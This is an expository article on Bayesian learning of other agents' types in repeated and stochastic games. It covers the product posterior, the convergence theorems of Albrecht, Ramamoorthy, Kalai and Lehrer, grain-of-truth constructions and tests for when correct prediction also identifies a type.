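# Learning Other Agents' Types by Bayesian Updating: Which Update Rules Converge to the Truth

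## The setting: types, beliefs and what there is to learn

Type-based reasoning is a method in game theory and artificial intelligence for acting among others whose behaviour is not known in advance. The agent using it, here called the learner, has a finite list of possible behaviours, called types, and starts with a probability for each. As the others act, the learner compares their actions with what each type would have done, shifts probability towards the types that fit, and chooses its own actions accordingly. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) lists adaptive user interfaces, robots in elderly care and automated trading as possible uses. In such settings, an unfamiliar agent could behave in almost any way, so learning its behaviour from scratch is hard.

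To check types against the observed actions, the learner can multiply the probabilities that each type assigned to those actions across rounds, add them, or score whole combinations of types at once. A rule that finds the truth in one kind of game can settle on a false belief in another.

### Games, histories and types

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round. In each round, they choose actions simultaneously, see each other's choices, and receive payoffs that depend on everyone's actions. The history H is the record of play so far.

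The running example is a small game in which a learner and one partner each choose between A and B. The learner earns 1 point if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The partner's type is either "always A" or "always B", and the learner does not know which.

A type is a complete rule of behaviour that gives a probability for each action after every history. We write π_j(H, a, θ) for the probability that agent j plays action a after history H if its type is θ. For the type "always A", this probability is 1 for A and 0 for B, whatever the history. Because the whole history is an input, a type can also copy the learner's last move, keep punishing an earlier one, or run a learning algorithm. Albrecht and colleagues treat a type as a black-box programme that takes in the history and returns action probabilities.

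Where the randomness occurs inside the programme makes no difference. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives the example of a programme that normally plays A but, with probability ε, tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. An observer sees A with probability 1 − ε/2, and in the theory that probability is the type.

When there are several other agents, a type profile assigns one type to each of them. If each agent has two possible types, there are four profiles for two agents and 1,024 for ten.

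Many tasks also have surroundings that change as the players act. To cover them, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, defined the stochastic Bayesian game, which adds states and a random draw of types. In each round, the game draws the players' types from the type distribution, written Υ, and each player learns only its own type. Each player then draws an action from the probabilities that its type prescribes, the players receive their payoffs, and the game moves, possibly at random, to a new state. Play stops at a terminal state, which represents a completed task. In one of their test problems, players move around a grid and collect food, and some items are too heavy for one player to lift alone. One type heads for the closest food it can see, and another heads for the food nearest the centre of the group.

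A repeated game is the special case with one state and no terminal state. Reasoning about this case loses little generality, because adding an artificial player whose moves are the changes of state turns a game with many states into a single-state game. Albrecht and colleagues do this in their proofs.

The learner knows the rules and its own payoffs, and it sees every state and action. It does not know Υ or which types the others can have. Seeing every action is a restrictive assumption, and proofs that rely on it may not carry over to settings without it. *RecBayes* (2025) presents a teamwork method for such a setting, in which the agent never needs to observe the full state or its teammates' actions.

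### Bayes' rule with one part left open

For each other agent j the learner has a prior P_j(θ), its probability for type θ before it has seen any action. After history H its belief, the posterior, is

Pr_j(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P_j(θ) / [ Σ_θ′ L(H | θ′) · P_j(θ′) ]

The likelihood L is a non-negative number that measures how well a type fits the history. The sum in the denominator runs over every type on the list and makes the beliefs add up to one.

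In textbook Bayesian updating, L is the probability of the data given the hypothesis. But the hypothesis "agent j has type θ" is ambiguous if j's type can change between rounds, so L can be defined in more than one way. Albrecht and colleagues leave L unspecified so that they can compare different definitions.

Multiplying and adding likelihoods can give different beliefs by the second round. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), language models play a repeated game against an opponent of one of two types: the first plays A with probability 0.28, the second with probability 0.63. Suppose the two types are equally likely at the outset, and the opponent plays B and then A. After the B, both rules give a belief in the first type of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.37), about 0.66, because there is only one likelihood per type. After the A, multiplying gives 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202 for the first type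 and 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233 for the second, so the belief in the first falls to 0.46. Adding gives 0.72 + 0.28 = 1 for the first and 0.37 + 0.63 = 1 for the second, so the belief is exactly 0.50. With these two types, the additive rule returns the belief to its starting point after any history with as many As as Bs.

With several agents, the usual practice is to compute a posterior for each one and multiply these posteriors, so the belief in a profile of types is the product of the beliefs in its members. This assumes that the agents' types are independent, but their behaviour need not be, because each type can condition its actions on the full history, including what other agents did in the previous round.

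### Acting on the beliefs

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), introduced in the same work as the stochastic Bayesian game, turns these beliefs into actions. It is named after John Harsanyi, the economist who introduced types, and Richard Bellman, whose optimality equation relates the value of an action now to the value of the best actions afterwards. For each of the learner's actions, HBA works out what agents of each type profile on the list would do and adds the resulting payoff to the value of the best continuation. It averages these totals, weighting each profile by its posterior, and plays the action with the highest average, breaking ties at random. In the running example, a learner that gives "always A" a belief of 0.75 expects 0.75 points from playing A and 0.25 from playing B, so it plays A.

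HBA needs no separate rule for experimenting. It updates its beliefs after each imagined action as it looks ahead, so the expected payoff of an action that would reveal a partner's type includes the gains from the better choices that follow. It counts only the gains within its look-ahead, and looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. With two players and two actions each, ten rounds have 4^10 possible courses of play, a little over a million. Practical versions shorten the look-ahead or sample from it. Either way, any error in the posterior carries over into the expected payoffs.

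### From known odds to unknown partners

Harsanyi (1967) introduced types in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to avoid an infinite regress. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this regress with a single lottery. Each firm has a population of possible firms with different costs, finances and information, and a random draw picks the two that compete. A firm's type is its combination of these attributes. Each firm knows its own type, and both know the probabilities of the draw.

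It was a strong assumption that both players knew the odds. Albrecht and colleagues report, from what the game theorist Reinhard Selten told them, that the controversy over Harsanyi's idea centred on this assumption.

Game theorists later asked whether players could learn through repeated play what Harsanyi had assumed they knew. James Jordan in 1991, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993, proved that under certain conditions players can learn to predict one another. Game theorists mainly wanted to know whether play then reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists adopted these methods to help the one agent they control do well, and they have no reason to assume that the other agents reason as it does. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, explains that an agent can reuse models of earlier partners. If its list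 of possible types includes the true one or one close enough to it, a few observations are often enough to find it.

The problem of working with partners one has never met is now called ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to Bowling and McCracken (2005) and extends it to language models that must cooperate without shared training or an agreed protocol. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats the language model as a Bayesian learner, on the grounds that its predictions after reading the history of play work like predictions from a posterior.

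### How the others get their types

In Harsanyi's model, players know the probability distribution from which types are drawn. When an agent must learn about unfamiliar agents without knowing this distribution, what it can learn depends on how often types are drawn and whether they are correlated across agents.

With fixed types, each agent keeps one type for the whole game. Albrecht et al. call such a type distribution pure, meaning that Υ gives one profile probability 1. In the running example, the partner plays either A in every round or B in every round, so a single observation reveals its type.

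With redrawn types, the lottery runs again every round (their term is mixed). If Υ gives "always A" probability 0.7 and "always B" probability 0.3, the partner's actions look like tosses of a biased coin, and its type in each round is independent of its type in the last. Redrawing lets a few simple types stand in for one complicated type that nobody knows how to write down. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used this idea at a public science exhibition in London in 2012, where 427 visitors played 20 rounds of either Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors against HBA or a rival algorithm. They hypothesised that people switch between several simple behaviours, and gave HBA a short list of these. HBA won significantly more often than the visitors at Rock-Paper-Scissors. This is evidence that the description is useful against people over 20 rounds, but only weak evidence that people actually switch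 between behaviours in this way. Their model also let the lottery's odds drift over time. An agent that keeps a type for a dozen rounds and then changes it is neither fixed nor redrawn in the strict sense.

Redrawn types are independent if the probability of every profile under Υ is the product of one probability per agent, and correlated otherwise. For example, suppose a learner has two partners, and one fair coin toss per round decides which of them is "always A" while the other becomes "always B". Each partner plays A with probability one half, but the two never choose the same action. If the learner earns a point for matching at least one of them, it earns that point every round, yet a learner that assumes independence expects to earn it only three times in four.

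### Three things a learner might find out

A learner can aim to predict other agents' play, identify an agent's type, or find Υ. A guarantee for one of these aims need not cover the others, although people often call all three "learning the type".

A learner can predict another agent's actions perfectly without ever identifying its type. Suppose the running example also includes a type that plays A until the learner first plays B, and then plays B forever. A learner that always plays A will see only As from this type, just as it would from "always A", so it will never find out which of the two it faces. This matters only if the learner ever has a reason to play B.

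When types are redrawn each round, identifying an agent's type is of little use, because the learner can do so only after the agent has acted, and the type is redrawn before the next action. Only Υ carries forward, and the probability of an action in the next round is the average of the types' probabilities for it, weighted by Υ. Albrecht and colleagues call beliefs correct if they give the true types the same probabilities as Υ does. Good prediction still does not guarantee the right Υ. Suppose the types are "always A", "always B" and one that chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin. An agent that always has the coin-tossing type and an agent that is equally likely to be "always A" or "always B" in each round produce A and B with the same probabilities.

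When types are fixed, a learner can identify its partner's type and still learn very little about the distribution it came from. Suppose the partner's type is drawn once, before the first round, with probability 0.7 for "always A" and 0.3 for another type. After a thousand rounds against "always A", the learner knows the type but has learned next to nothing about the 0.7. If it began with every value of that probability equally likely, identifying its partner would raise its estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and further rounds would not change it. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, make the point in general: if chance moves only once, players learn about the particular draw, and the probabilities of the types that were not drawn do not affect where learning ends. A pure type distribution has all its weight on one profile because the draw is all there is to learn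 within a single game.

To learn the 0.7, the learner needs many games with newly drawn partners. A hundred games in which it identifies each partner would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.046. Dekel and colleagues observe that if agents keep their types and are randomly rematched each period, the types within a match are independent even when the original lottery correlated them. So a learner who wants to know which types occur together has to watch teams formed by the original lottery.

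The same authors describe a family of processes that contains both extremes. Chance picks a distribution over type profiles once, then draws types from it independently in every period. Types are fixed if the distribution puts all its weight on one profile, and redrawn each period if it is spread out. In either case, repeated play can reveal the distribution that chance picked, but not the odds with which chance picked it.

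### The true types are on the list

The convergence results for these update rules all assume that the hypothesised types for each agent include every type that Υ can assign to it. The list may also include types that Υ never assigns. If it omitted one that Υ can assign, no posterior could put probability on that type, and "correct beliefs" in the sense above would be impossible. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy admit that this assumption weakens the original problem, in which the learner had no idea what types its partners might have. The learner now has a list that contains the true types, as Harsanyi's players did, but it still doesn't know the probabilities with which Υ assigns them.

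How safely a learner can assume that its list contains the true type depends on where the list comes from. Experts can write the types by hand, a programme can generate them from the rules of the game, or a learning method can extract them from records of past play. None of these methods guarantees that the list includes the type of the next agent the learner meets. A learner with an incomplete list may still complete its task, but without correct beliefs.

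Listing the true type also doesn't help if the prior gives it probability zero, because updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability stays zero. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* places the corresponding condition on predictions, under which the agent must not give probability zero to anything that can actually happen. A learner with an explicit list can avoid the problem simply by giving every type on it a positive prior probability.

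## Fixed types: the product posterior learns to predict

If an agent keeps one type for the whole game, that type fixes the probability of everything the agent does after any history. The likelihood can then be what textbook Bayesian updating asks for: the probability of the observed actions given the type. This is the product posterior:

L(H | θ) = π_j(H⁰, a⁰, θ) × π_j(H¹, a¹, θ) × … × π_j(Hᵗ⁻¹, aᵗ⁻¹, θ)

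The superscripts count rounds from 0, so a⁰ is the agent's first action and H⁰ is the history before it. Game theorists use this formula in Bayesian games, and Albrecht and colleagues report that most type-based work in AI uses it too.

### Three updates by hand

In the game where the learner earns a point for matching its partner, suppose the partner now has one of two random types. "Mostly A" plays A with probability 0.8 in every round, and "coin" plays A with probability 0.5. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The partner then plays A, A and B.

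| Partner plays | Product for "mostly A" | Product for "coin" | Belief in "mostly A" | Forecast of A next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.685 |
| A | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| B | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.506 | 0.652 |

The forecast is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, weighted by the beliefs. The single B almost cancels the two As because it is stronger evidence. "Coin" is 2.5 times as likely as "mostly A" to produce a B, while "mostly A" is only 1.6 times as likely as "coin" to produce an A, so the two As together favor "mostly A" by a factor of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

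The learner does not need to store the product. It can get the same beliefs by multiplying each current belief by the probability that the type assigned to the latest action, then rescaling so that the beliefs add up to one. This is also safer on a computer, because the raw product for "coin" halves every round and after 1,075 rounds is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to distinguish from zero.

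Early beliefs can fluctuate, as they do here, but the evidence accumulates. Suppose the partner is "coin" and plays A in 20 of 40 rounds. Each pair of one A and one B multiplies the odds in favour of "coin" by 0.25/0.16, or about 1.56, so after 40 rounds the odds are about 7,500 to 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy turns this tendency into a guarantee about predictions. Suppose that the type distribution is pure, that an HBA learner uses the product posterior, and that its prior gives every hypothesised type a positive probability. Then for any ε > 0 there is a time t such that, for every τ ≥ t,

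(1 − ε) · P_Pr(H^τ, H^∞) ≤ P_Υ(H^τ, H^∞) ≤ (1 + ε) · P_Pr(H^τ, H^∞)

for every infinite history H^∞ with P_Υ(H^τ, H^∞) > 0. Here P_Υ(H^τ, H^∞) is the true probability that play continues from H^τ as H^∞ prescribes, and P_Pr(H^τ, H^∞) is the probability that the learner's beliefs give to the same continuation. The theorem also relies on the standing assumption that the list contains the true type.

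With ε = 0.01, the learner assigns a probability between 0.297 and 0.303 to a continuation whose true probability is 0.300. The bound covers the entire future, including events a thousand rounds away.

Read literally, though, the inequality covers very little when types are random. Against "coin", every infinite continuation has probability zero, so the condition P_Υ > 0 excludes them all. Users need the form of the guarantee given by Kalai and Lehrer, whose 1993 theorem the proof extends. They stated their inequality for sets of continuations, such as "the partner plays A at least six times in the next ten rounds", and left out an exceptional set of probability below ε. Their conclusion holds with probability one, not after every conceivable history. For example, a "coin" partner could in principle play A for ever, which would make the learner sure of "mostly A", but the probability of this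 is zero.

The theorem gives no value for t, and t can be very late. Suppose the list contains "always A" and a type that plays A in every round except round 1,000,000, when it plays B. The two types play identically until then, so a learner that began with a belief of 0.5 in each still has that belief when the round arrives. If the partner is "always A", the learner gives A a probability of only 0.5 in round 1,000,000, after 999,999 rounds of nearly perfect forecasts.

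### Why the predictions become correct

Kalai and Lehrer built on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two people who watch the same random process with different beliefs. The theorem gives a condition under which their forecasts become arbitrarily close, which statisticians call merging. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for a learner that may follow any policy, so the learner's predictions become correct even if it chooses its actions badly.

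In the example, the learner gave the partner's three actions probabilities of 0.650, 0.685 and 0.284 as they came. Their product is 0.1265, exactly the average of the two types' probabilities for the whole record, 0.128 and 0.125. For any finite list of types and a record of any length, the product of the learner's forecasts is the average of the types' probabilities for that record, weighted by the prior beliefs. If the true type has prior probability w, the learner therefore gives every possible history at least w times its true probability.

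Let R be the learner's probability for the history so far divided by its true probability. R starts at 1 and never falls below w. It also does not rise on average. Each round multiplies R by the forecast probability of the action that occurs, divided by its true probability. Under the true probabilities, the average of this ratio is a sum of forecast probabilities, which is at most one. R is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, so it converges to a finite limit with probability one. Since R cannot approach zero, the factor by which it changes over any later stretch of play approaches one. That factor is the learner's probability for the stretch divided by the true probability, so the predictions merge with the truth.

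The belief in the true type always equals w/R. It can fall, but rarely by much, because R has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A learner that starts with a belief of 0.5 in the true type therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever seeing it fall to 0.05. With several other agents, w is the product of the priors for their true types.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that the learner's total prediction loss has a bound proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, so long lists of types are practical, at least in the number of rounds they require. For a partner with two actions, the expected sum of the squared forecast errors over an infinite game is at most half the natural logarithm of 1/w. With ten equally likely types, the forecast therefore misses the true probability by 0.1 or more in at most 115 rounds on average. With a thousand types, the limit is 345 rounds.

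A bounded sum of squares also explains the known speed of merging. Sandroni and Smorodinsky proved in *The speed of rational learning* (1999) that forecasts of the near future approach the truth at the rate 1/√t, except in a set of rounds whose share of all rounds tends to zero. If the error exceeded 1/√t in some fixed share of rounds, the squared errors would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The rate cannot be improved, and the exception for rare rounds cannot be dropped, as the type that deviates in round 1,000,000 illustrates. Learning is much faster when types differ in every round. Against "coin", the odds grow by about a quarter per round, so the error shrinks exponentially.

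### Absolute continuity and the grain of truth

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem assumes absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive true probability also has positive probability under the learner's beliefs. A prior satisfies this condition if it contains what Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the others actually follow. A learner with fixed partners, a complete list of types and a positive prior always has a grain of truth. If types change every round, the learner may not have one, because the actions then come from a lottery over types, and that lottery is usually not on the list.

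Absolute continuity is more than a learner needs for good short-term forecasts. Sandroni (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A learner with a smooth prior over all biases gives probability zero to the true bias. It therefore gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads equals that bias, although this event is certain. Yet its forecast of the next toss converges to the true bias.

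Sandroni also analyzes a coordination game in which the players receive 2 points each for (top, left), 1 point each for (bottom, right) and nothing otherwise. Each player treats the other's choices as tosses of a coin with unknown bias and has a uniform prior over that bias. In the first round, the player who chooses between top and bottom expects left with probability 1/2. Top is the better choice whenever that probability exceeds 1/3, so this player picks top. The other player reasons in the same way and picks left, and they play (top, left) for ever. After 99 rounds, each expects the other to repeat the choice in the next round with probability 100/101. But each assigns a probability of only 1/2 to the other repeating it for the next 100 rounds, and a probability of zero to the other repeating it for ever, as the other in fact does.

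In weak merging, the learner's forecasts become correct for any fixed number of rounds ahead, while in strong merging they become correct for the whole future at once. Kalai and Lehrer found that absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for strong merging, and Sandroni gives another proof. Replacing a finite list of types with a continuous family, such as every possible bias, typically gives up strong merging but keeps weak merging. The loss is small for a learner that plans ten rounds ahead.

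### From one state to many

Kalai and Lehrer's result covers repeated games, which have no changing state. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy extend it to stochastic Bayesian games by adding a player called nature, whose types and actions are the states of the original game and whose payoff is always zero. In each round, the game draws nature's type using the original game's state transition probabilities, and nature plays the action that matches its type. The other players learn nature's type before they act, so they know the current state, as in the original game. Their strategies and payoffs now depend on nature's type instead of the state.

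Everyone in the new game behaves as before. The construction also gives nature a strategy that returns the original transition probabilities for future rounds, so the learner's look-ahead stays the same. Nature's type keeps changing, but this does no harm because every player sees it and doesn't have to infer it. The learner must know the transition probabilities, as HBA assumes. If it had to learn them too, its hypotheses would need to cover the environment as well as the partners.

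### The corrigendum

In 2014, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy published a stronger version of Theorem 1 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They claimed that, under a pure type distribution, HBA with a product posterior would eventually learn the true type distribution. They later withdrew this claim in a corrigendum because they had wrongly assumed that Kalai and Lehrer's result, which concerns predictions, also implies knowledge of the type distribution. The proof did not change.

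The ratio R shows how the learner can come to predict well without identifying the true type. The prediction argument requires only that R converge, but the belief in the true type, w/R, reaches one only if R falls to w. Two types that act alike along the path of play keep the same relative odds forever. For example, "always A" and the type that switches to B only if the learner does act alike as long as the learner plays A.

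### When every player learns this way

So far, the partners' behaviour has been given in advance. The theorem applies even to a partner that learns, provided its learning algorithm is on the learner's list. A problem arises when the partner is also a Bayesian learner, whose own list is supposed to contain the first learner's strategy.

Meulemans and colleagues describe the loop. Agent 1 computes its best strategy against its list of possible strategies for agent 2. If that strategy is missing from agent 2's list, agent 2 can add it. But then agent 2's beliefs change, so its best strategy changes and may be missing from agent 1's list. If agent 1 adds it, agent 1's best strategy changes too. For both agents to have a grain of truth, each agent's list must already contain the other's best response to its beliefs over its own list.

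Kalai and Lehrer proved that if players achieve this, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The survey article *Belief Learning* notes that this result covers only the path of play. The players' expectations about how others would respond to a deviation can stay badly wrong forever.

The economist John Nachbar showed, in papers of 1997 and 2005, how hard the condition is to meet. He asked whether players could hold beliefs over sets of strategies with three properties:

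- learnability: whichever strategies from the sets the players use, they learn to predict the path of play;
- richness: a set that contains a strategy also contains certain simple variations on it;
- consistency: each player's set contains a best response to that player's own beliefs.

For large classes of repeated games, no combination of beliefs and strategy sets has all three properties. Suppose, for example, that each player believes the other's choices depend only on the last k rounds. The sets of such strategies are rich and the strategies in them are learnable, but a best response to this belief requires a memory longer than k rounds, so the players' own strategies fall outside the sets.

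The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) illustrates it with a game in which both players earn nothing if they choose the same action. A player that always chooses heads might meet an opponent that also always chooses heads. Under learnability, the player must come to expect heads from its opponent, and choosing heads is then a mistake. In the games the result covers, every strategy has such an opponent.

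Norman objects that this opponent is also hurting itself. If both players chose well given their beliefs and predicted each other correctly, they would never choose heads together forever, so requiring them to be able to learn that path is excessive. He requires only that players can learn the path that their own near-optimal strategies produce. This weaker condition, together with consistency, is still enough for play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

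How much this helps depends on the game. In Sandroni's coordination game, an opponent trying to minimize the first player's payoff can hold it to an average of 2/3 of a point by playing left one time in three. If the first player commits to a single action, the opponent can hold the payoff to zero. Nachbar's result applies to games with a gap between these two payoffs. Norman instead computes what the first player gets by committing to an action when the opponent responds in its own interest, which is 2 points here, so the gap disappears. The gap remains in matching pennies, where one player wins a point if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ. A hostile opponent can hold the first player to 1/2, and a first player who commits to an action gets nothing even when the opponent is only responding in its own interest. For games like this, Norman proves that the impossibility persists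 if players are impatient enough.

He also shows that in coordination games where actions are in equilibrium exactly when they match, players who start with a uniform prior over all strategies of bounded memory can learn to coordinate if they know the memory bound and it is long enough.

None of this undermines Theorem 1 for a single learner whose partners have types on its list. But *Belief Learning* notes that no belief can learn every strategy, so every list leaves out some behaviour. Whatever the learner's prior, an opponent could work out the learner's forecast each round and play the action the learner considers less likely. With two actions, the learner would then never assign probability above 1/2 to the action the opponent is certain to play.

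### Constructions that secure a grain of truth

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs over the class itself. Ordinary programmes cannot compute these best responses by simulating one another, because player 1 would simulate player 2 simulating player 1 without end. The construction therefore gives all programmes access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probability that a programme will produce a given output, even if that programme consults the same oracle.

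A program could try to make the oracle wrong by asking which of the program's two outputs is less likely and then producing that one. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with even odds, so both outputs have probability 1/2 and neither answer is wrong. Randomisation also lets the class avoid Nachbar's result. Part of his richness condition requires every randomised strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the randomised one makes reasonably likely, and some strategies in this class have no such counterpart.

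In a known repeated game, players who hold a suitable prior over the class and respond optimally to it eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about later rounds, they end up choosing each side about half the time. If the players don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling. Each player draws one hypothesis from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then tends to one.

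These guarantees depend on two strong idealisations. The first is the oracle, which a programme can approximate ever more closely but can never determine how close it is. The second is that every player uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for humans, although they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture.

Meulemans and colleagues instead give agents beliefs over "universes", each of which describes the surroundings, the other agents and the agent itself, so the agent also predicts its own actions. If the true universe has positive prior probability, the predictions merge with the truth by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. To meet that condition for a very wide class of universes, they prove the existence of a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programmes that use the predictor itself. It is an alternative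 to the reflective oracle.

Play then approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to beliefs that may link its own choice to the others'. This need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, two copies of the same agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can both cooperate, because each treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate.

Both constructions concern prediction, not the identification of types: their hypotheses are programmes, and many different programmes produce the same behaviour.

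## When correct prediction also reveals the type

With fixed types, the product posterior's forecasts become correct whether or not the learner ever identifies the type it faces. To identify the type, the learner needs to keep getting evidence against every false type, but that evidence may stop after a single round.

### One switch and no more evidence

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a partner who punishes. In each round the learner and the partner choose between C and D. If the learner played C in the previous round, the partner plays C. If the learner played D, the partner switches with probability λ to playing D forever, and otherwise plays C. There are two types, λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, and the learner starts with a belief of 1/2 in each.

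Suppose the learner plays D and the partner switches at the first chance. This has probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other, so the beliefs become 1/6 and 5/6. From then on both types play D with certainty, so later actions don't change the beliefs. The learner's forecasts are now perfect, as Theorem 1 requires, but if the true λ is 0.1, the learner will give the truth a probability of 1/6 for the rest of the game.

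A later switch is more informative. Each D after which the partner does not switch multiplies the odds in favour of λ = 0.1 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the switch itself divides them by 5.

| The partner switches at chance number | Final belief in λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.393 |
| 4 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.975 |

A learner that keeps playing D until its partner switches ends up favouring the true type 73% of the time if λ is 0.1, and 87.5% of the time if λ is 0.5. It never becomes certain, because every switching time is possible under both types. More patience doesn't help, since the partner can switch only once. A learner that never plays D stays at 1/2.

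### A test for any finite list

Let Λ be the likelihood of a false type divided by the likelihood of the true one. The learner's odds on the false type are the prior odds times Λ. Each round multiplies Λ by q/p, where q is the probability of the observed action under the false type and p is its probability under the true type.

Under the true type, Λ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. If the false type can play something the true type never plays, Λ drifts downwards instead. Either way, Λ therefore converges with probability one, like R, the ratio behind Theorem 1. The belief in the true type tends to one if the limit is zero for every false type on a finite list, but some doubt is permanent if the limit is positive for even one of them. In the trigger example with λ = 0.1 and a switch at the first chance, Λ for the false type stops at 5.

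The limit is zero with probability one exactly when the two types' distributions over infinite play paths are mutually singular, meaning that some set of paths has probability one under the true type and zero under the false type. "Mostly A" and "coin" are mutually singular because the share of As tends to 0.8 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The two trigger types are not, because any set of paths possible under one is possible under the other.

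Both directions of this claim have short proofs. Under the false type, the probability of any set of paths is at least the average of Λ's limit over that set, weighted by the paths' true probabilities. If the set has probability one under the true type and zero under the false type, that average is zero, so Λ tends to zero under the true type. Conversely, suppose Λ tends to zero under the true type. Under the false type, the chance that Λ ever falls below a small number ε is at most ε, so the chance that it falls below every positive ε is zero. The paths on which Λ falls below every positive ε therefore form a separating set.

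Singularity is hard to check directly, but there is a version that goes round by round. Given the history, the squared Hellinger distance between two types' next actions is

h² = 1 − Σ_a √( p(a) · q(a) )

It is 0 if the types give every action the same probability and 1 if they have no action in common. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, states the test for a false type that rules out nothing the true type can do. The two distributions are mutually singular if and only if the sum of the h² is infinite with probability one under the true type. If the sum is finite with probability one, every event with positive probability under the true type also has positive probability under the false type, and the learner's doubt never goes away. Kakutani proved the result in 1948 for independent rounds. Because types react to the history, the result must be extended to dependent rounds, and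 Levy takes that extension from Shiryaev's textbook *Probability*.

The half of the theorem that a learner relies on has a short proof. Under the true type, the average factor by which √Λ changes in a round is the sum of p × √(q/p), which equals 1 − h². Dividing √Λ by the product of all the factors 1 − h² so far gives a quantity that stays the same on average, so it converges to a finite limit. If the h² add up to infinity, the product goes to zero, so √Λ does too.

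In the trigger example, each chance to switch adds about 0.106 to the sum, and the rounds after the switch add nothing. "Mostly A" and "coin" add only 0.051, but they do so in every round.

### Differences that fade

The test is most useful when types grow more alike over time. Levy gives a simpler sufficient condition for this case. If the squared distances between the types' action probabilities add up to infinity, the types are mutually singular.

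Suppose the partner is "coin", and the false type plays A with probability 1/2 + 1/(4n) in round n. The squared differences between their probabilities add up to about 0.10 over an infinite game. "Mostly A" and "coin" differ by 0.3, and 0.3² is 0.09, so an infinite game provides about as much evidence for telling the false type from "coin" as one round provides for telling "mostly A" from "coin". The learner therefore never becomes certain which type the partner is.

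Now suppose the false type plays A with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√n) in round n. The squared differences add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the belief in "coin" tends to one. But the learner can expect to need about four quadrillion rounds to reach odds of 99 to 1, so the two cases are the same for any game that people or machines will actually play.

In some intermediate cases, whether the others learn a player's type depends on chance. Levy builds a game in which one player has two equally likely types, which behave identically except in a sparse series of special rounds. In those rounds the first type always plays R. The second plays L with a small probability that shrinks so quickly that its sum over all special rounds is finite. If the player is of the first type, each R slightly raises the others' belief that it is, but that belief starts at 1/2 and never exceeds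 2/3. If the player is of the second type, a single L reveals its type, but the probability that it ever plays L is at most one half.

Levy's six-player game settles a question that Kalai and Lehrer had left open. They had shown that rational learners eventually play almost as if they knew one another's payoffs, even if they never learn them, in the sense that play approaches approximate equilibria. They asked whether play must also approach exact equilibria, and in Levy's game it does not. Four of the players respond so strongly to the unresolved doubt that when they wrongly give L a probability of one in a million, each shifts its play by a percentage point. The errors in belief have a finite sum, so the forecasts merge with the truth, but the squared shifts in play add up to infinity, so by the same test actual play is mutually singular with the play of every exact equilibrium. The payoff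 consequences are small, since play remains an approximate equilibrium throughout.

### How long it takes

For types that differ in every round, the speed of learning comes from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected gain per round in the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true type:

KL = Σ_a p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

If the partner is "mostly A" and the false type is "coin", the expected gain in log odds per round is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 requires a gain of ln 99, about 4.6 nats, which takes about 24 rounds. If the partner is "coin" and the false type is "mostly A", the gain is 0.223 nats per round, and the learner needs about 21 rounds.

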